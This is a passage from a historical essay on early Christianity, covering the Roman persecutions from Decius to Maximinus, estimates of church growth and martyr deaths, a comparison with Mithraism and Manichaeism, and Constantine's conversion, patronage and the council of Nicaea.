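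Cyprian, the bishop of Carthage, first put off the question of readmitting lapsed Christians until a council could meet, then allowed the sick to return if they had a confessor's letter. In 251 the African bishops readmitted penitents who had bought certificates of sacrifice without sacrificing, and offered communion to those who had sacrificed if they were dying. In May 252, expecting another persecution, they readmitted everyone who had done penance, on the grounds that every Christian was now in danger of death. The church in Alexandria followed a policy similar to the African one of 251.

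Readmitting lapsed Christians probably affected the size of the church more than all the executions did. Ehrman's growth rates give about 680,000 Christians in 250. If half of them had lapsed and the bishops had permanently excluded them, the church would have needed about 24 years at 34% growth per decade to make up the loss. The figure of one half is only illustrative, though Cyprian's account suggests that a larger share lapsed in Carthage.

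### Valerian, Gallienus and forty years of peace

The emperor Valerian tried a different method in 257. He ordered the clergy to conform to Roman religion, exiled bishops who refused, and forbade Christians to hold meetings or visit their cemeteries. In 258 he ordered the execution of bishops, priests and deacons who held to their faith. Christian senators and knights were to lose their property, and their lives if they persisted, while Christians on the imperial staff were to become slaves on the emperor's estates. A few hundred arrests could remove the church's leaders and its richest donors.

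The bishop of Rome died with four of his deacons, and the proconsul of Africa had Cyprian beheaded outside Carthage. But banishing a bishop could backfire. The prefect of Egypt sent Dionysius to Cephro, a village with no Christians, where he gathered a new congregation and preached until the prefect moved him closer to Alexandria.

After the Persians captured Valerian in 260, his son Gallienus ended the persecution, gave back places of worship and cemeteries, and wrote to the bishops guaranteeing them free use of both. Gallienus had thus acknowledged that this property belonged to the churches, which helps to explain why Aurelian was later willing to judge a dispute over one of their buildings.

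The peace lasted for more than forty years. According to Eusebius, emperors appointed Christians as governors and excused them from sacrifice, and congregations replaced their churches with larger ones. The number of Christians multiplied by three and a half between 260 and 303 at Ehrman's growth rate, and by more than four at Stark's. Whatever the true rate, Diocletian faced a much larger and richer church than Valerian had.

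### Diocletian's four edicts

Diocletian ruled with three colleagues, each responsible for part of the empire. He presented himself as the protégé of Jupiter, and in 302 he ordered severe penalties for the Manichaeans. Around the same time, he began forcing Christians out of the army and the palace, after diviners blamed a failed sacrifice on attendants who had made the sign of the cross. According to Lactantius, a Christian professor living in Diocletian's capital, Nicomedia, Diocletian's deputy Galerius pressed for wider action. Lactantius says the emperor agreed only after consulting an oracle of Apollo, and even then insisted that there be no bloodshed.

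On 23 February 303 soldiers demolished the church at Nicomedia. *Diocletian Persecution*, a collection of translated sources, sets out the sequence of orders that followed:

| Edict | What Diocletian ordered |
|---|---|
| First, February 303 | Demolish churches, burn Christian books, remove Christians from high rank and re-enslave freedmen in the imperial household who stayed Christian |
| Second, spring or summer 303 | Imprison the clergy |
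| Third, autumn 303 | Free the clergy who sacrifice, and torture those who refuse |
| Fourth, early 304 | Make everyone sacrifice |

Officials probably also treated the first edict as a ban on Christian meetings. The third edict was apparently a response to complaints from the provinces that the prisons were full.

Some rulers enforced the edicts more harshly than others. In Gaul and Britain, Constantine's father Constantius pulled down churches but seems to have done nothing more. His senior colleague Maximian enforced the first edict thoroughly in Italy, Africa and Spain, but Kinzig finds few deaths there under the fourth. In *A Note on the Great Persecution in the West*, Frend (1965) points out that Eusebius said the persecution lasted "scarcely two years" in the West and eight in the East, and suggests that Valerian's persecution may have killed more people in the West. An inscription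 from Numidia commemorates Christians who suffered in "the days of incense-burning", so some African officials did demand sacrifice.

Many Christians got by with evasions. At Cirta, officials collected 36 books from the houses of church readers. The bishop of Carthage claimed to have hidden his scriptures and left the officials some heretical works. In Egypt, litigants now had to sacrifice before a court would hear them, and a surviving letter shows that a man named Copres sent a pagan friend to do it for him. The bishop of Alexandria set a penance of six months for this trick.

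Some governors also tried to avoid executing Christians. In Palestine, officials dragged clergy to the altar, made them touch the sacrifice and let them go, even when they shouted that they had not sacrificed. In Alexandria, the prefect Culcianus gave Bishop Phileas five hearings and offered to let him sacrifice "to the Lord alone". The bishop's lawyers then claimed that he had already sacrificed in private. Phileas denied it, and Culcianus had him beheaded. Culcianus was reluctant to kill a distinguished man, but he also presided over terrible tortures.

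After Diocletian abdicated in 305, his successors Galerius and Maximinus Daia kept up the persecution in the East. Maximinus, who controlled Syria and Egypt, had officers call people to the temples by name from prepared lists. In 309 he had food in the markets sprinkled with wine from sacrifices, which annoyed pagans as well. Governors sent hundreds of Christians to the mines, many of them with one eye gouged out and the tendons of one foot cut.

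Galerius gave up the persecution on 30 April 311, when he was dying. He allowed Christians to worship and rebuild their meeting places, and asked them to pray for the empire and its rulers. In a letter to the governors, Maximinus's chief minister admitted that there was no point in trying to force Christians to sacrifice. Within months, however, Maximinus resumed the persecution. He encouraged cities to petition for the expulsion of Christians, and appointed a high priest in every city and a superior priest in every province. He relented only in December 312, and his rival Licinius defeated him the following spring.

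### How many died

Kinzig cites the church historian W. H. C. Frend's 1965 estimate of 3,000 to 3,500 deaths in the Great Persecution, and adds that a recently published history of the bishops of Alexandria gives 643 deaths for that city alone. Eusebius says that executioners in southern Egypt sometimes killed a hundred people in a day. At that rate they would have reached Frend's total in five weeks, so either such days were very rare or the estimate is too low.

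If there were between 3 and 6 million Christians in 300, the persecution killed between one in 860 and one in 2,000 of them. Even on Heather's lowest figure of 600,000 Christians, it killed no more than one in 170. A church of 3 million growing by 26% per decade adds about 70,000 people a year, so it would have replaced 3,500 dead in less than three weeks. Even if the true death toll were ten times Frend's figure, replacing the dead would have taken six months.

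Candida Moss's case that Christians exaggerated their persecution depends partly on what counts as persecution. According to *Responsible Remembrance* (2014), a critical review of her book in Christianity Today, she calls what Nero and Decius did "prosecution" and reserves "persecution" for Diocletian's edicts, a distinction the reviewer finds forced. In the Publishers Weekly interview *Were Early Christians Really Persecuted?*, Moss says that martyr stories became more dramatic with each retelling and that church leaders used them to attract people to the faith. Carey (2013) writes in *The Myth of Persecution, by Candida Moss* that her basic position "will surprise few historians".

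Kinzig defines persecution as any violence or threat of violence by officials that was connected, even indirectly, with the victims' religion. Decius's order fits this definition whether or not he had Christians in mind. Kinzig also thinks that several thousand deaths are far from negligible, and that survivors of Roman torture and prisons were usually damaged in body and mind.

Moss is right that the total number of deaths was small, but that total understates what ordinary Christians went through. In 250 almost every adult Christian had to choose between sacrificing, paying a bribe, fleeing and risking prison, and Christians in the East faced the same choice again after 304. The number who gave way and never came back would matter more to the church's growth than the number killed, but no source records how many never came back.

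### Why the persecutions failed

Persecution failed even where it was prolonged, which weakens the usual explanation that it was too short. Decius's persecution lasted about a year, Valerian's three, and Diocletian's two in the West, but Diocletian's also failed in the East, where it lasted eight. Nearly forty years of persecution in Persia failed too. King Shapur II had bishops, priests and ascetics executed there from about 340, and a later king recognized the church in 410.

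Valerian's persecution ended with a change of emperor, since his son reversed it at once, but this explains the end of the other persecutions less well. Decius's officials seem to have stopped persecuting Christians while he was still alive, and Galerius, who had pushed for the Great Persecution, called it off himself. Reluctant and corrupt officials certainly saved lives, but even Maximinus, who had willing governors and lists of names, had no more success.

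A better explanation is that the emperors demanded an act that was easy to perform and changed little. Someone who had burned a pinch of incense could be back among Christian friends the next day, begging the bishop for forgiveness. The traditional cults had no congregation to receive such people, no instruction to give them and nobody to notice if they stayed away. Maximinus's new hierarchy of priests may have been an attempt to provide some of this, but it lasted barely a year.

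Later Christian emperors had more success against the Donatists, an African church that had split from the main one in a quarrel over clergy suspected of handing over scriptures in 303. Honorius banned the Donatist church in 405, forcing its members into the Catholic Church, and renewed the ban in 411 and 412, after which only scattered congregations survived. The Catholics used the same scriptures and already had bishops, buildings and weekly services for the people soldiers brought in, while the pagan emperors had nothing comparable to offer Christians.

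Tertullian, who had seen executions in Carthage, called the blood of Christians seed, meaning that killing them made the church grow. Martyrdom may have strengthened those already in the church. Kinzig notes that accounts of the martyrs of 259 repeatedly mention Cyprian, whose death the year before had become an example to them. In Tarragona, Christians went to the arena by night to collect the ashes of their bishop. The evidence that martyrs won over outsiders is much weaker. Justin says that Christian courage impressed him, but he is one convert among many thousands, and most martyr stories reached their full form after persecution had ended.

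Persecution could also have strengthened the church by driving out half-hearted members, but in 251 and 252 the bishops took the penitent ones back. The growth curves cannot show whether persecution sped up or slowed growth, because their rates are averages over a century or more. Egypt can be roughly compared with Gaul and Britain. Egypt's Christians suffered as badly as those of any province between 303 and 311, yet on Depauw and Clarysse's figures most Egyptians were Christian by about 350. In Gaul and Britain, where the persecution killed almost nobody, Christians remained few. Persecution did not stop growth in Egypt, but this does not prove that it helped, since Egypt probably had many more Christians to begin with, and therefore more people to arrest.

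## Mithraism and Manichaeism, two rivals that did not win the empire

Christianity outlived its persecutors, but most of the cults that spread through the empire in the same centuries died out. Studying Christianity alone makes it easy to mistake any of its features for the cause of its success. If a religion that failed also had missionaries, sacred books or bishops, these cannot have been enough by themselves. Two useful comparisons are Mithraism, the worship of a god whom his Roman followers thought of as Persian, and Manichaeism, the religion of Mani, a prophet who began preaching in Mesopotamia around 240.

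### Men in caves

Worshippers of Mithras met in small windowless rooms that they called caves. They ate a sacred meal on benches along the two side walls, facing an image of the god killing a bull. Initiation could be frightening. A cup from Mainz on the Rhine shows a seated leader aiming a bow at a naked, cowering man. Some groups had seven grades, from Raven up to Father. Beck (2002) says in *Mithraism* that virtually every group had at least one Father in charge of its worship, but that there is "not a shred of evidence" for any authority above the single group. Members still sacrificed to the public gods, as everyone expected them to.

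The cult of Mithras spread fast. Hutton (2026), in *Mithras*, says it appeared in Italy in the 90s AD and was present from Britain to Mesopotamia within fifty years. The historian Manfred Clauss counted just over 420 sites, about 1,000 inscriptions and 700 images of Mithras killing a bull. These finds are most concentrated in Rome, its port Ostia and the Rhine and Danube frontiers, and sparse in the Greek-speaking East, where Christianity was strongest.

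Beck says that soldiers, minor officials and fairly successful freedmen were over-represented among the cult's members. Gordon (*Mithraism*, 2005) thinks its reputation as mainly military comes from where archaeologists happened to dig, since it now seems that almost every small town in the north-western provinces had a shrine. His best evidence is a list from Virunum, in modern Austria, that names 98 members over about 18 years, of whom only one was a private slave and none were women.

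The Virunum group added a little over five names a year, or fewer if the list began with a founding group. A Christian congregation of 100 needed about as many new members a year to match Ehrman's growth rate, so the cult of Mithras seems to have recruited almost as well as a church, at least in this town.

### Why the cult stayed small

Hutton estimates that a shrine held at most 20 people seated or 40 standing. The 420 known sites would have held between 8,400 and 16,800 people if all had been in use at the same time. Archaeologists have certainly missed many. Filippo Coarelli estimated that Rome alone might have had 700 shrines, with room for 14,000 to 28,000 men, which is comparable to the lower estimates for the church of Rome in 251. But even twenty times the known number of shrines would have held at most half as many people as the 680,000 Christians that Ehrman's growth rates imply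 for 250. The cult of Mithras looks larger than it was because its rooms are much easier to identify than early Christian meeting places.

Excluding women held Mithraism back more than its small shrines did. When a group outgrew its shrine, some members moved to another, and Christians also met in houses. But the exclusion of women kept out half of all adults and left a member's wife and young children with no place in the group, so nobody grew up in the cult as Paeon and Euelpistus had grown up in the church. New members also kept their other gods, so the cult could gain worshippers without weakening any rival.

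The groups may also have had little contact with one another. Martin (2018), in *Was There a Network of Roman Mithraists?*, argues that the cult moved when the army or the civil service moved its members. For example, four soldiers of the emperor's guard founded a group on the Greek island of Andros after they were transferred there from Rome. Martin finds no sign that such a group kept in touch with the one its founders had left. *Connected Communities in Roman Mithraism* (2017), which reports on a shrine at Apulum in modern Romania, disputes that the groups were isolated and points to a social network across the whole province. Gordon notes that worshippers carried miniature reliefs in their luggage and could find a recognizable cult at the other end of the empire. But nobody has found a Mithraic equivalent of Cyprian's letters, in which bishops checked one another's credentials and sent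 money to distant churches.

Better organization would not necessarily have saved Mithraism. The cult of Jupiter Dolichenus, a Syrian storm god, also spread through the Roman army. It was more centralized than Mithraism, with priests linked to its home city, and more open, admitting soldiers' families and other civilians, but it disappeared about a century earlier. Martin, following Collar, connects its end with the breakdown of army communications in the third century.

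Mithras's worshippers were loyal and respectable, and no pagan emperor persecuted them. They had little official help, though in 308 Diocletian and his fellow rulers restored a shrine of Mithras at Carnuntum on the Danube and called the god the protector of their empire. The cult declined steeply from the 380s and was gone by about 400. Hostile Christians wrecked some shrines, invaders may have wrecked others, and some worshippers seem to have closed their own. Many members had been soldiers and officials, whose careers depended on the emperor, so they probably found the cult easier to give up once the emperors were firmly Christian.

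The French historian Ernest Renan wrote in 1882 that if some mortal illness had stopped the growth of Christianity, "the world would have been Mithraistic". He was struck by the fellowship, the initiations and the sacred meal, which looked so Christian that Justin accused demons of copying the Christian one. But Renan believed the cult admitted women, which the membership lists contradict. And a cult that left its members free to worship every other god could not replace those gods. If Christianity had died out, Mithras would probably have remained one popular god among many.

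### Mani's planned religion

Manichaeism was much closer to Christianity than Mithraism was. Mani was born in 216 in Babylonia, which passed from Parthian to Persian rule in the 220s, and grew up in a strict baptist sect that honoured Jesus. He taught that Light and Darkness, two eternal powers, had become mixed in the world, and that his followers could help free the Light. He called himself an apostle of Jesus Christ and the last in a series of messengers that included the Buddha and Zoroaster, the prophet of the Persians.

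Mani thought that earlier religions had failed because each had stayed in one region and one language, and its founder had left others to write its books. He therefore wrote his own scriptures, mostly in Syriac, a language of Syria and Mesopotamia, and had his disciples translate them. He also sent out missionaries. Adda went to the Roman Empire, and Ammo, who knew Parthian, went to north-eastern Persia. Followers eventually read Manichaean books in Greek, Latin, Coptic, Parthian, Sogdian, Uighur and Chinese. A single leader in Mesopotamia headed Mani's church, with 12 teachers, 72 bishops and 360 presbyters below him.

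Manichaeism had two levels of membership. The elect gave up meat, wine, sex and property, and could not farm or even pick fruit, because they believed that plants contained light. Hearers could marry, work and own land. They brought the elect their daily food, which the elect were supposed to purify by digesting it. The hearers hoped to be reborn among the elect. Strict churches risk driving people away, and this arrangement looks like a good solution, because only the most committed had to live under severe rules.

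The most famous hearer was Augustine, later the Catholic bishop of Hippo in North Africa. He joined as a student in Carthage around 373, at 19, and stayed for about nine years. His *Confessions* is hostile to the doctrine but is good evidence of how the religion spread. He brought several friends into it, and his Catholic mother for a time refused to let him eat at her table. He began to lose confidence when Faustus, a celebrated Manichaean bishop, couldn't answer his questions about astronomy. He still lodged with a hearer in Rome after that, and Manichaean acquaintances helped him get a professor's post in Milan.

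The letters from Kellis, the Egyptian village whose Manichaean households barely show up in a count based on personal names, show an ordinary community. A father called Makarios tells his son Matthaios to study his psalms every day, in Greek or Coptic, and to practise his handwriting because there are books to copy. Another boy, Piene, is travelling with a senior Manichaean known as the Teacher, who is having him learn Latin, presumably for work further west. In other letters, the writers ask women at home for oil and food. Excavators also found word lists for translating Syriac religious terms into Coptic. Missionary work, family life and the textile trade went on in the same houses.

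### Emperors against Mani, and a khan in favour

Diocletian ordered the persecution of the Manichaeans, probably in 302, a year before he began persecuting the Christians. In a rescript, or written reply, he told the governor of Africa to burn the leaders together with their scriptures, execute followers who persisted, and send those of high rank to the mines. He objected that the sect was new and attacked older religions, and that it came from Persia, Rome's enemy.

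Manichaeans had some relief after that. In the 360s Libanius, a professor in Antioch who worshipped the traditional gods, asked the governor of Palestine to protect a harmless group who honoured the sun without sacrificing animals. He doesn't name them, but most historians take them to be Manichaeans. He says they lived in many parts of the world but were few everywhere.

Christian emperors then returned to Diocletian's policy against the Manichaeans, though at first with milder penalties. The first entry on them in *Imperial Laws and Letters Involving Religion AD, 364-395*, a set of summaries, dates from 372, when Valentinian I and Valens banned their meetings, ordered the punishment of their teachers and confiscated their meeting places. In 381 Theodosius I and his colleagues barred Manichaeans from inheriting property or leaving it in a will, but exempted children who became Catholics.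 A year later they set up special courts to hear accusations.

The later laws listed in *Imperial Laws and Letters Involving Religion, AD 395-431* are harsher. In 399 the governor of Africa received orders to find and punish Manichaeans. From 407 they could not buy, sell or make contracts, their slaves were free to leave them, and governors who failed to punish them faced fines. That November the emperors also offered a pardon to anyone who joined the Catholics. The repetition suggests that officials enforced the laws unevenly, and in 443 the bishop of Rome was still uncovering Manichaeans in the city. But Manichaeism never recovered in the West, and Justinian made it a capital crime in the 520s.

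Rulers further east treated Mani's followers according to their own interests. The Persian king Shapur I let Mani preach for some thirty years, but a later king, Bahram I, imprisoned him, and he died there in the 270s. Manichaeism had its greatest success in 763, when Bögü, khan of the Uighurs, a Turkic people who ruled Mongolia, adopted the religion after meeting its priests in China. According to a Manichaean text, he put one person in charge of every ten to urge the others to good works. The Chinese emperors needed Uighur cavalry, so they allowed Manichaean temples in their cities. Bögü's successor killed him in 779 and turned against the religion for some years. After the Kirghiz destroyed the Uighur state in 840, the Chinese government closed the temples within three years. Uighurs who had resettled further west, around Turfan, kept a Manichaean court until about 1000, when Buddhism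 replaced Manichaeism there.

### What the three cases rule out

| | Christianity | Cult of Mithras | Manichaeism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusive worship | Required, though some members ignored it | No | Required, though some members also attended Catholic churches |
| Women | Yes | Almost none before the fourth century | Yes, as hearers and as elect |
| Households | Yes, including children and slaves | No | Yes, among hearers |
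| Local leadership | Bishop, presbyters and deacons | One or more Fathers | Bishops and presbyters, under a leader in Mesopotamia |
| Common funds | Regular collections, largely for the poor | Members paid for shrines and meals | Gifts from hearers, mainly to feed the elect |
| Repression in the empire | Local from 64; empire-wide for about 4 years in the 250s and up to 10 after 303 | None until the late fourth century | From 302 into the sixth century, with pauses |
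| Royal support | Roman emperors from 312, almost without a break | Occasional gestures | Shapur I and the Uighur khans, but no Roman emperor |

The cult of Mithras differed from Christianity in nearly every feature in the table, so it is weak evidence about any single one. Manichaeism is a more useful comparison because it had planned missions, translated scriptures, bishops, exclusive worship and families who passed on the faith. It also spread through personal ties, as Augustine's friends show. Since Manichaeism did not win the empire, these features cannot have been sufficient for Christianity's success, though they may have been necessary.

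Two other explanations, charity and births, are stronger because the religions did differ in these respects. Augustine says that Manichaeans would not give bread to a beggar from outside the faith, because only the elect could free the light in it. He also says that they advised hearers to avoid having children. He was attacking his former church, but both practices follow from its doctrine. A religion whose alms went mainly to the elect could hardly win over the poor as Julian said the Christians had, and it would have gained fewer members through births.

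The table leaves out another difference, the ages of the religions. Diocletian issued his rescript only about 62 years after Mani began to preach. By Ehrman's growth rates, Christianity had fewer than 6,000 followers in the whole empire at the same age, around the year 92, and about 50,000 at 132 years old, Manichaeism's age in 372. If Manichaeism had grown as fast as Christianity, it would still have been tiny when the emperors set out to destroy it, so its failure in the West doesn't show that it was less persuasive.

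Christians at that stage had also faced a milder policy. Trajan had told Pliny not to seek them out. Diocletian, by contrast, ordered the burning of Manichaean leaders, and the emperors of 399 wanted Manichaean followers found. Christianity had some 220 years to grow before an emperor put its members at risk throughout the empire, while Manichaeism had about 60.

Much therefore depended on what emperors did, but Constantine could not necessarily have made any religion he liked the religion of the empire. If Manichaeism had grown at the same rate as Christianity, it would have had about 9,000 followers in 312, against perhaps 3 million Christians, who already had bishops in hundreds of cities. Bögü's example shows that a ruler could take up a faith with few local followers and establish it at court within a few years, but that the faith then depended heavily on the next ruler.

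## Constantine's conversion and patronage, 312 to 337

Constantine, like Bögü, adopted the faith of a minority of his subjects, but unlike him ruled for another 25 years and left the throne to sons who shared it. His father's troops had proclaimed him emperor in Britain in 306, and at first he controlled only the north-west of the empire. He took Italy and Africa from his rival Maxentius in 312 and the East from Licinius in 324.

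### The accounts of the vision

The earliest story of a vision is about Apollo. In 310 Constantine put down a revolt by his father-in-law Maximian, Diocletian's former colleague. Soon afterwards an orator at Trier described the march home in a speech to the emperor, which Bhola (2015) quotes at length in *A Man of Visions*. Constantine had turned off the road to "the most beautiful temple in the whole world", probably the shrine at Grand in eastern France. The orator said that he saw "your Apollo, accompanied by Victory" there, offering him laurel wreaths that each promised thirty years.

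The orator had reasons to emphasize this. He came from Autun, and said he hoped Constantine would visit Apollo's shrine there too. He also announced that Constantine was descended from the emperor Claudius II. This was fiction, but it gave Constantine a claim to his title that did not depend on the disgraced Maximian.

In the same year the mint at Lyon began striking coins dedicated to "the unconquered Sun, companion" of the emperor. Richardson's *Constantine's SOLI INVICTO COMITI Coinage* describes them as among the most common and longest-lasting of the reign. Many people identified the Sun god with Apollo.

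Constantine defeated Maxentius at the Milvian Bridge, outside Rome, on 28 October 312. Lactantius wrote the first Christian account of the battle within about three years. In the Bibliothek der Kirchenväter translation of his *Of the Manner in Which the Persecutors Died*, Constantine "was directed in a dream" to put "the heavenly sign", probably a cross with a looped top, on his soldiers' shields. Lactantius does not mention a vision in the sky. He also reports that an angel taught Licinius a prayer in a dream in 313, and Bhola thinks Lactantius modelled Constantine's dream on that one.

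In July 315 the Senate dedicated an arch in Rome to celebrate the victory. Its inscription, in World History Encyclopedia's translation, attributes Constantine's success to "divine inspiration and his own greatness of spirit" without naming a god. Judaism and Rome's *The Arch of Constantine* (2022) reports that Richard Brilliant took "divine inspiration" to mean the Christian vision, while Noel Lenski found that pagan authors often used the same words about Apollo. Elizabeth Marlowe points out that anyone approaching from the south saw a colossal statue of the Sun god through the arch. The soldiers carved on it have no Christian sign on their shields, and reused reliefs show the emperor sacrificing. Because senators chose the words and the sculptures, the arch is better evidence of what they thought would please Constantine than of what he believed.

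The best-known account of Constantine's vision was the last to be written. Eusebius described the battle without any vision in his *History of the Church*, then added one in the *Life of Constantine*, which he wrote after the emperor's death in 337. In the extract published as *The Conversion of Constantine*, Constantine is on campaign some time before the battle when he and his whole army see a cross of light above the sun early one afternoon, with the words "Conquer by this". That night Christ appears to him in a dream and tells him to copy the sign, and at dawn he orders a jewelled standard. Eusebius says that Constantine told him the story and swore to it.

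Eusebius says Constantine swore that the story of the vision was true, so Constantine probably did tell it, but long after the event. The standard Eusebius saw carried portraits of the emperor and his children. Constantine had only one son in 312, so this standard must have been made or altered later. It is also odd that no one mentioned the message in the sky for 25 years if an army had read it.

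Peter Weiss, a German ancient historian, proposed in 1989 that all the stories of Constantine's visions go back to a double solar halo that Constantine and his army saw in 310. In a solar halo, light passing through ice crystals can form rings around the sun, with bright spots on them and rays in the shape of a cross. Weiss suggested that Constantine first took the bright spots for Apollo's wreaths, then decided after a dream in 312 that he had seen the cross. Timothy Barnes, a leading historian of the reign, praised the theory for removing "all the contradictions in the ancient evidence which have worried historians".

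Fowler, in *Eusebius of Caesarea Life of Constantine*, finds Weiss's halo theory rather far-fetched, and Raymond Van Dam called it reductionist. Bhola objects more specifically that Weiss has to suppose the halo made Constantine turn off the road, whereas the orator has him turn off first and see Apollo afterwards, in a speech that otherwise keeps events in order. Bhola still thinks the accounts share one origin, and suggests that the orator left out the halo because Romans took it as an omen of civil war. This would explain the omission, but it makes the theory hard to test, since the only account of a sight in the sky is also the latest.

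Constantine could have reinterpreted an earlier experience even if he never saw a solar halo. Ehrman's *Constantine's Vision(s)* describes a version of the theory in which Constantine eventually came to think that he had understood the vision as Christian all along. The Unification Church members Stark knew had revised their memories in much the same way.

### Politician or believer

The Swiss historian Jacob Burckhardt argued in *The Age of Constantine the Great* (1853) that Constantine was a calculating politician who used the church and had no real religion. The Sun god coins and the vague wording on the arch fit this view. Constantine also kept the title of *pontifex maximus*, the chief priest of the traditional cults, and had his son Crispus executed in 326.

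Norman Baynes, a British Byzantinist, replied in the late 1920s that Constantine was a sincere Christian who thought he had a mission, and Barnes later agreed. They thought he spared the old cults at first only out of caution. Baynes wrote that the later change of policy "entailed no change of spirit, only a change of method". Bhola objects that this picture comes largely from Eusebius's *Life*, a work of praise. But the emperor's own letters provide earlier evidence. In the spring of 313, months after the battle, Constantine told the proconsul of Africa that contempt for the Christian religion had put the state in great danger and that respect for it had brought Rome good fortune. As far as anyone knows, the proconsul was not a Christian, so Constantine had little reason to pretend to him.

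The American historian Harold Drake separates Constantine's belief from his policy, calling them "compatible, but not identical" (quoted in the Bryn Mawr Classical Review, 2000). Drake thinks Constantine wanted a form of worship, centred on one highest god, on which Christians and many pagans could agree. For example, the prayer Constantine wrote for his soldiers to recite on Sundays addresses a single god and doesn't mention Christ. In 324 he urged Christians and pagans to live in peace and leave each other alone. According to *In Defense of Constantine* in First Things, Drake and his former student Elizabeth DePalma Digeser trace this policy to Lactantius, who argued that worship is worthless unless people offer it freely.

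Peter Heather suspects that Constantine had been a Christian all along. According to the Westar Institute's review of his book *Christendom*, Heather notices that the emperor changed his public religion after each victory. Constantine honoured Hercules, his father's patron, in 306, Apollo after defeating Maximian, and the cross after defeating Maxentius. He declared himself unambiguously Christian only in 324, when he had no rivals left. Heather thinks Constantine's mother was a Christian, and perhaps his father too, and that a story of sudden conversion spared him from explaining why he had behaved as a pagan during the persecution.

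Constantine's declarations of faith do match his victories, but that pattern fits a late convert who was grateful to a new god each time he won as well as it fits a secret Christian who gradually revealed his faith. Eusebius also says that Constantine converted his mother, which counts against a Christian childhood. The Westar reviewer accepts that Constantine declared himself in stages, but finds the case that he was a Christian from birth less convincing.

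Most of these disagreements matter less once belief and advantage are no longer treated as opposites. According to First Things' *Between Burckhardt and Baynes*, Drake accuses Burckhardt of anachronism for imagining a "purely political" motive in the fourth century. A contributor to *Constantine Religious Faith and Imperial Policy* makes a similar charge and sees no reason to doubt that the conversion was sincere. Emperors believed that gods decided battles. Even in Eusebius's pious account, Constantine chooses his god by comparing results, a calculation only a believer would make. Constantine notes that emperors who trusted in many gods came to bad ends, while his father, who honoured only one, did well.

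Wallraff (2001), in *Constantine's Devotion to the Sun after 324*, collects evidence that Constantine gave up the other gods slowly. In the palace that stood on the site of the Lateran in Rome, excavators found a painting of the Sun god rising from the sea, with horses over three feet high. On the same wall is a Christian sign from about 315, four inches tall. A silver coin of 315 shows a small Christian emblem on a helmet, but mints struck far more coins honoring the Sun, a few of them after 324. Around 330 Constantine put a statue of himself, wearing the Sun's crown of rays, on a column in his new capital, Constantinople. In public, he first added Christianity to his existing religion and slowly came to look like a convert, though he never quite gave up the imagery of the Sun.

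### What a minority could offer an emperor

Christianity was an odd choice if Constantine was looking for support. Christians made up between 3 and 10% of the empire's population, or 1.8 to 6 million people, and they were scarcest in Gaul and Britain, where he had his army. Few soldiers and hardly any senators belonged to the church. Maxentius had also tolerated the Christians in Italy, so Constantine could not win them over just by stopping persecution. The Irish historian J. B. Bury, whom Peter Brown quotes in The New York Review of Books, called Constantine's revolution "perhaps the most audacious act ever committed by an autocrat".

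Although Christians were a minority, they had advantages as allies for Constantine. They were well organized, and after ten years of persecution many would be grateful to a protector. They were most numerous in the East, where his rivals ruled, and Egypt's Christians were worth having as allies long before he invaded the East in 324. He could also hope to become the undisputed patron of their church, whereas the temples already had many patrons among the old families.

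Constantine could have sought the bishops' goodwill by giving them money while continuing to worship the Sun, so these advantages explain his generosity better than they explain his faith.

### Property, money and legal powers

Constantine and Licinius met at Milan early in 313 and agreed on a religious policy for the whole empire. The agreement is usually called the Edict of Milan, but the surviving text is a letter that Licinius sent to governors in the East, so Schlager Group's *Laws Ending Persecution of Christians in the Roman Empire* calls it the Letter of Licinius. In the translation in Galerius and Constantine's *Edicts of Toleration 311/313 AD*, Galerius's edict of 311 allows Christians to worship as long as they keep good order. The letter of 313 removes the conditions and gives everyone the right to follow any religion, so that "any Divinity whatsoever in the seat of the heavens"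 might favour the emperors and their subjects.

It also ordered the return of confiscated churches and other property, free of charge, to the Christians as a body. Anyone who had bought such property could ask the state for compensation. Christianity was now legal and its churches could own land, but it ranked no higher than any other religion.

Constantine went further in his own provinces. In letters translated as *Laws for Christians*, he ordered the proconsul of Africa to return the church's gardens and buildings at once. He also sent Caecilian, the bishop of Carthage, 3,000 *folles* (bags of coin) to share among the clergy, using a list from Hosius, a Spanish bishop at court. Caecilian could ask the emperor's treasurer for more if that was not enough.

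He also freed Caecilian's clergy from compulsory civic duties. These duties fell on the richer townsmen who served on town councils. They had to pay for public services and make good any shortfall in the taxes they collected, so exemption could save a family from ruin. Within about ten years Constantine was trying to keep rich men out of the clergy, ruling that towns should replace dead clergymen with poor men because the wealthy had to bear their public burdens. These laws are some of the clearest evidence that his favours changed people's behaviour, since he would not have needed them unless men had been joining the clergy to escape their civic duties.

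*Imperial Laws and Letters Involving Religion, AD 311-364* summarizes his other measures, some of whose dates historians dispute:

| Year | What Constantine did |
|---|---|
| 316 | Let owners free their slaves in church, before a bishop |
| 318 | Let Christians take lawsuits to a bishop, whose ruling had the force of a judge's |
| 320 | Repealed the old penalties for staying single or childless |
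| 321 | Made Sunday a day of rest, except for farmers, and let anyone leave property to the church |
| 324 | Told eastern governors to help repair and enlarge churches |
| 326 | Limited the clergy's exemption to Catholics, and ordered a church over the tomb of Jesus |
| 333 | Ordered officials to enforce bishops' judgments, and paid for 50 large Bibles |

The right to receive bequests probably mattered most in the long run, because church property was never divided among heirs. Constantine also built on a scale that no congregation could have afforded. He gave the Lateran in Rome to the city's bishop and built a huge basilica beside it.

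Constantine left most of the old religion's public role alone. In 321 he told officials to consult soothsayers, as custom required, when lightning struck a public building. Eusebius claims that Constantine banned sacrifice in 324, but historians disagree about whether he did.

Towns could also benefit from becoming Christian. Constantine made Maiuma, the port of Gaza, a separate city because its people had become Christians, while Gaza remained pagan.

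### The council of Nicaea

Constantine had to decide who the real clergy were because he paid one group and not another. Caecilian's opponents in Africa, later called Donatists, asked the emperor to judge between them. He sent the case to a council at Rome in 313 and a larger one at Arles in 314. He paid for the bishops' travel, letting each use state carriages and bring two junior clergymen and three servants. When the Donatists still refused to give way, Constantine heard the case himself and ruled for Caecilian in 316. He used force against them for a few years, then gave up in 321 and ordered officials to leave them alone.

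After taking the East, Constantine found a worse dispute there. Arius, a priest in Alexandria, taught that the Son of God was not eternal as the Father was, and his bishop had expelled him. In 324 Constantine wrote to both men that they were quarrelling over trifles. When the letter failed to end the dispute, he summoned bishops from all over the East to Nicaea in 325, and more than 200 came. He burned the written complaints they had brought against one another, asked them to agree, and backed a creed declaring the Son to be of the same substance as the Father.

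Constantine exiled Arius and some of the bishops who sided with him, including Eusebius of Nicomedia (not the historian). In Cyprian's day, bishops could only break communion with a colleague they thought was wrong, but now the emperor could remove him.

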